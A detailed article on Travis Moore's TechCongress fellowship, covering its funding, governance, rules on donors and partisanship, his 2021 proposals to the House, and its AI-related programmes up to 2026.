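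The defence fellowship also has a weakness that TechCongress avoids. The Pentagon helped to choose the fellows, and the network aimed to keep them working for the department afterwards. A fellow on a committee that oversees the Pentagon would have had some reason to scrutinise it less closely.

TechCongress created the second programme, the Congressional Digital Service Fellowship, itself. When the pandemic emptied the Capitol in 2020, committees had to hold hearings remotely, and members still introduced bills by dropping a sheet of paper into a wooden box. TechCongress placed the team with the House Select Committee on the Modernization of Congress to work on such problems. Unlike the main fellowship, which advised on technology bills, the team worked to improve how Congress itself used technology.

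Moore meant the digital service fellowship to run only once. The leaders of both parties in the House, Steny Hoyer and Kevin McCarthy, had proposed a permanent digital service, and he wanted to test the idea while a nonprofit carried the political risk. TechCongress did not renew the fellowship. The House later set up a digital service under its chief administrative officer, though it might have done so without the trial because Hoyer and McCarthy already supported the idea.

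### #CongressToo

In November 2017, while running the fellowship, Moore co-founded #CongressToo, a group of former congressional staff. Women in many industries were then speaking publicly about sexual harassment. The group organized an open letter asking congressional leaders for mandatory harassment training and a better way to handle complaints. In his 2021 testimony, Moore put the group's size at 1,500.

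At the time, an aide who wanted to sue over harassment first had to go through counselling and mediation, and public money could pay for a settlement. The reform that became law in December 2018 removed those requirements and made members personally repay settlements for their own harassment. It also extended workplace protections to interns and fellows, including the people Moore was placing.

In his biography in the testimony, Moore credits the group with having "spearheaded" the reform, which is probably too strong. Representative Jackie Speier of California had campaigned on the issue for years and introduced a bill that November, and several members resigned over harassment allegations within weeks. Congress was already under a good deal of pressure, and the letter added more from people who knew the workplace firsthand.

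## TechCongress as an independent nonprofit since 2021

TechCongress became independent of New America in 2021, most likely in the autumn. The TechCongress Foundation, the charity that now runs it, paid Moore $45,802 that year and $210,454 in 2022, according to ProPublica's Nonprofit Explorer, a database of charities' tax returns. If his salary was about the same in both years, he was on its payroll for only the last two or three months of 2021. Hewlett had sent its earlier grants for the fellowship to New America, but on 26 October 2021 it awarded $250,000 directly to TechCongress, according to the Hewlett Foundation's *TechCongress*.

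Moore had been preparing for this since 2015, when lawyers began helping him apply for tax-exempt status. Cause IQ, which compiles data on nonprofits, dates the foundation to that year. ProPublica has no full tax return from it before 2021, and charities with less than $50,000 in income don't have to file one, so the foundation probably handled little money while New America housed the fellowship. Hewlett also paid for a year of planning to help TechCongress "grow into its own permanent entity", according to the Hewlett Foundation's *For Organizational Planning*. New America presented the move as a sign of success, under the headline *TechCongress Grows Into Independent Organization*.

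As an independent nonprofit, TechCongress could take grants and employ people in its own name, but it had to publish its accounts and rely on its own board. Independence also separated it from the Open Technology Institute, which campaigned on bills before Congress.

TechCongress's tax returns for 2022 to 2024 list three directors: Laura Moy as president, John Yaros as treasurer and Moore as secretary. Waxman, whom Wiley Rein named as a board member in 2015, does not appear in them. Moy is a Georgetown law professor who previously worked on technology policy at New America. Yaros, a specialist in finance and national security, is a former TechCongress fellow, according to the organization's staff biographies. Neither is paid. All three directors have ties to TechCongress or its former host, New America. These ties may make it harder for the board to challenge Moore or judge his pay, which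 had risen to $251,175 by 2024.

### Grants and hiring targets

The largest recorded grant since the separation came from the Knight Foundation, which announced $2.5 million on 25 May 2022, according to Knight Foundation's *Communities*. The Civic Tech Field Guide, a project directory, lists a Knight grant of the same date as $2.25 million. The higher figure is probably right because it brings Knight's total closer to the $3.9 million that TechCongress reported after the new grant. Knight had given $250,000 in 2016 and $1 million in 2018, so the total would be $3.75 million with the higher figure and $3.5 million with the lower. Knight may have recorded $250,000 of the award separately, but that is a guess.

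Accounts also differ on what the money was for. TechCongress announced that it would bring 60 technologists to Congress by 2026, increase its yearly intake from 16 to 24, and see a third of its fellows become permanent staff. FedScoop's *TechCongress to place 120 more technologists with lawmakers* gave the target as about 120 new fellows, of whom about 40 would be hired. Offices had already kept about 20 earlier fellows, so another 40 would make 60. The announcement's "60 technologists" were probably these permanent staff rather than new fellows, because an intake of 24 a year would produce 60 fellows in two and a half years.

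Intake grew for a while. TechCongress had placed 65 fellows by May 2022 and 109 by early 2024, according to the Bertelsmann Foundation's introduction to its interview with Moore. But only 16 fellows arrived in January 2026, the same number as before the grant. Hiring fell further behind. By December 2025, 35 fellows had become congressional staff, according to TechCongress' *From Fellows to Staffers*. That is about 15 more than in 2022, when the hope was for 40. The 35 seems to be a running total, so some may have left Congress.

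Other foundations gave smaller amounts. Hewlett added $200,000 in May 2022 and $250,000 in September 2024. The Ford Foundation approved $615,000 in November 2023, partly to help TechCongress hire staff. The Packard Foundation gave $450,000 in 2023 and another $450,000 in 2026.

TechCongress's income rose from $2.5 million in 2021 to $4.6 million in 2024, and it spent less than it received each year. By the end of 2024 it had net assets of $6.2 million, a little over two years' spending. Some of that is probably money for later years, since charities usually record the full amount of a multi-year grant when the funder promises it. TechCongress is still in a comfortable financial position, though Hewlett says it will have succeeded when it is "no longer necessary".

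### Moore's proposals to the House

In April 2021, a few months before the separation, Moore gave the House modernization committee a long list of proposals along with his story about the cybersecurity vote. The most consequential proposal was a public register of congressional fellows. Each entry would list the fellow's expertise and host office, the amount and original source of the placement's funding, and any organization the money passed through. Sponsors would also have to register every year. Moore told the committee that there was no comprehensive list of the fellowship programmes operating in Congress.

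He also wanted the ethics rules for departing staff to cover fellows, who would then have to wait a year before lobbying their former office. Without such a rule, a company could hire a fellow straight out of an office and send that person back to lobby former colleagues.

The rest of the list was mostly about getting outsiders into permanent jobs. Moore told the committee that 865 technologists had applied to his programmes in the past year, so he saw no shortage of candidates. He blamed the way congressional offices hired, and proposed a central job board, an end to advertisements that do not name the member, and software that hides applicants' names from reviewers. He also proposed giving former fellows faster consideration for certain federal programmes and letting fellows obtain security clearances through their host offices. He asked Congress to expand its defence fellowship and create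 similar ones for committees working on subjects such as energy and finance.

Several of these ideas would have helped TechCongress, but the register and the lobbying limit would have placed new duties on it and its fellows, which makes those two more persuasive as proposals for the public good.

It is unclear how many of the proposals the House adopted. The defence fellowship does not seem to have expanded in Congress, judging by its 2022 class. The House made its digital service permanent in January 2022, but Moore had told the committee that a pilot was already under way.

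### The dispute over who pays

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker, was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Its backers included Silicon Valley billionaires, and it had ties to the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic (Fortune, 2023). Critics feared the fellows would draw Congress towards AI's long-term risks and away from more immediate problems. The dispute centred on the fellowship run by the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which had started with $2.9 million from Open Philanthropy, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*.

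Politico also examined AI fellows whom the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) had placed in Congress. Five companies supplied about 35% of that programme's operating funds, according to Asia Business Daily's *MS and Google Allegedly Bypass Salary Payments to AI Researchers*. Three of the donors, Google, IBM and OpenAI, said they aimed to help Congress understand and regulate technology. An AAAS official replied that the companies had no say in which researchers AAAS hired or where they worked.

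Companies that pay for AI advisers have a financial interest in the laws those advisers work on, whereas Open Philanthropy's critics objected to its view of which dangers matter most. A funder with such a view can promote it without instructing anyone, by supporting a programme that recruits people who already share it. The AAAS official's assurance about hiring would answer part of that worry, but a promise not to interfere after placement would not. However, the member of Congress decides whether to accept a fellow and whether to follow the fellow's advice. An office that turns a fellow away may end up asking a lobbyist the same questions, as Moore had done in 2013.

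The criticism also applies to TechCongress's model, since private donors pay its fellows to advise lawmakers, though other organizations ran the programmes in dispute. Horizon and TechCongress fellows toured Capitol Hill together and attended an event with congressional staff in January 2026, according to TechCongress (2026), and AAAS has helped TechCongress run a conference. These professional contacts are not evidence of shared funding. The register Moore proposed in 2021 would have let anyone look up who was paying the fellows in all three programmes.

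### TechCongress's own rules

TechCongress says it goes well beyond what congressional ethics rules require. It takes no money from technology companies or other corporations, and no funder supplies more than 25% of its budget, according to TechCongress' *About Us*. Funders have no influence over fellows' selection, training or placement. TechCongress takes no positions on policy and places fellows equally with the two parties. An undated copy of the rules on the jobs site Diversify Tech sets the funding limit at 20%, so TechCongress has changed the figure.

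Whether TechCongress complied with the 25% rule depends on how a multi-year grant is counted. Its largest grant in 2024 was over $1.3 million, according to Impala, another compiler of nonprofit data, which does not name the donor. That is about 45% of what TechCongress spent that year and 28% of its income. The grant broke the rule if it was for one year, but if it was spread over two, it would have been within the limit at about 22% of annual spending.

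Other grants come close. Ford's $615,000 grant covered one year from October 2023 and equals 25% of TechCongress's spending in 2023 or 21% in 2024. If Knight's $2.5 million was spread evenly over four years, each year's portion would have been 26% of spending in 2022 and 22% in 2024. TechCongress may well be keeping to its rule on average, but it relies heavily on a few foundations.

The ban on corporate money is harder to check. All the funders named above are foundations, but two other 2024 funders, the Silicon Valley Community Foundation and the New Venture Fund, often pass on money from other donors. Cause IQ lists a $622,825 grant from the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. Many of that foundation's donors made their fortunes in technology, and they can recommend grants without being publicly named. Nothing suggests that a company paid for this grant, but Moore wanted the original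 source of such grants made public.

The claim of equal placement is roughly accurate for 2026. TechCongress lists 15 placements, with eight for Democrats, six for Republicans and one for the House Appropriations Committee, which has a Republican majority. If that last placement counts as Republican, the split is eight to seven. In 2019 the split was five to three in the Democrats' favour. Fellows have traditionally chosen among the offices that want them, so TechCongress presumably achieves the balance partly by recruiting enough people who are willing to work for Republicans.

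InfluenceWatch, a project of the conservative Capital Research Center, has other grounds for disputing TechCongress's claim to be nonpartisan. It points out that Moore worked for a Democrat and built his earlier training projects for Democratic staff, and that New America and Ford supported the launch. It also objects to TechCongress's commitment to "diversity, equity, and inclusion", which it considers a left-of-centre ideology.

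TechCongress's general reply is that it is "fiercely nonpartisan", and it makes ideological diversity one of its two core values. An older version of the other value, on Idealist's *TechCongress* page, put diversity, equity and inclusion at the centre of all its work, while the current one calls for a government that reflects "the backgrounds and lived experience of all Americans". InfluenceWatch is right about Moore's background, and most of TechCongress's early support did come from institutions that conservatives regard as left-leaning. But InfluenceWatch gives no example of TechCongress favouring Democratic offices or steering a fellow's advice, and it acknowledges that both parties receive fellows. The evidence supports a suspicion about the organization's culture more than it supports a charge that TechCongress serves one party.

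### AI and the executive branch

When the Bertelsmann Foundation interviewed him in early 2024, Moore thought Congress was talking a great deal about AI but neglecting its own ability to understand it. President Biden had ordered federal agencies to appoint chief AI officers and recruit specialists, but Congress had provided almost no new money for this. Congress had held "insight forums" on AI with outside experts, but Moore said he had not seen enough discussion among its leaders about hiring their own technical staff. He feared that existing staff would leave unless they got better resources.

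Moore did not think outside experts could fill the gap. His example was the 2018 hearing at which Senator Orrin Hatch asked Mark Zuckerberg about Facebook's business model. An expert who briefs a committee beforehand cannot help when a witness gives an unexpected answer, but an aide sitting behind the senator can suggest the next question. Moore said the European Parliament had the same weakness, despite a more formal system for consulting experts. He added that TechCongress was, to his knowledge, the only group bringing technical expertise into policymaking, although AAAS and Horizon already had AI fellows in Congress.

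TechCongress's next project, a few months later, was the AI Safety Fellowship, which would place several experienced technologists in executive-branch agencies for a year from August or September 2024, with a stipend of $190,000. Possible placements included the departments of Commerce, State, Energy and Homeland Security. Fellows would help carry out Biden's order by, for example, assessing the risks of AI models and advising on tests of their capabilities. TechCongress promised to run the programme only once. It hoped to show agencies that technologists were worth hiring, as it believed its digital service fellowship had shown the House.

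This was an odd choice for someone who had just complained that Congress was looking after the agencies and not itself, though there were practical reasons for it. The agencies had urgent work under the order and little money to pay AI specialists, and the stipend was high enough to compete for people who would otherwise have to take a very large pay cut.

TechCongress later renamed the programme the AI Security Fellowship. It also replaced "safety" with "security" in a passage of the programme's description about helping agencies "advance AI safety", and left the rest of the passage nearly unchanged. The duties and start dates stayed the same, and the reason for the new name is unclear.

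It is also unclear who received the fellowships, or whether TechCongress filled them all. President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, about five months after the fellows were due to start. TechCongress's description of its programmes leaves out the AI fellowship but includes the digital service fellowship, which also ran for a single round. This omission makes it unlikely that the AI fellowship was a notable success.

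Its regular fellows have played a more visible part in AI policy. They helped organize the Senate hearing with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, according to TechCongress' *What we have done*. In 2026, nine of the 15 placements explicitly include AI. One fellow is working on AI and energy for Representative Julie Fedorchak, a North Dakota Republican, and another on AI regulation and data centres for Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat.

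### The fellowship in 2026

*Trading startups for statutes* (2026), a column reposted on the site QOSHE, reports that TechCongress had placed about 140 people in Congress by February 2026 and that over two-thirds of its fellows stay in the public sector afterwards. The retention figure is in line with the "key metric" Moore adopted in 2016, but it comes from TechCongress itself and covers far more than jobs in Congress.

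The five fellows whom Congress hired in 2025 are better evidence of progress toward Moore's original goal of getting committees to employ technologists. Ilona Bodnar became a technical policy adviser to the Senate's homeland security committee, and Rahul Hebbar joined the staff of the House Foreign Affairs Committee to work on export controls and technology standards. The other three went to members' own offices, two Republican and one Democratic.

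Even so, specialists remain rare. In October 2026, no House member appeared to employ an aide who worked only on AI, Irwin (2026) reported in Transformer, an online publication about AI. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, was about to recruit one, though as a fellow. He told Irwin that in other offices the person who handles AI also covers several other subjects. Dhruv Kathuria, a former TechCongress fellow whom Representative Jan Schakowsky hired in 2025, covers labour, trade, consumer protection and telecommunications along with emerging technologies.

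Moore has also begun to promote the idea in state legislatures. In October 2025 he opened a two-day meeting in Washington for people from 13 states who ran science and technology fellowships or wanted to start them. TechCongress organized it with S&T Impact Advisory Group, a consultancy that supports such programmes, to help the states' own fellowships recruit technologists. TechCongress (2025) announced no plan to place its own fellows in state capitals. Participants named fundraising as their biggest difficulty. A national association of state legislatures had given some of them planning grants, but each programme would still need to raise money to pay its fellows.

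TechCongress has grown from Moore alone in early 2016 to a staff of six, not counting interns. It recently added a managing director, Amy Studdart, previously interim director of the Oversight Board, which reviews decisions about content on Facebook and Instagram. Moore was still executive director in late November 2026.
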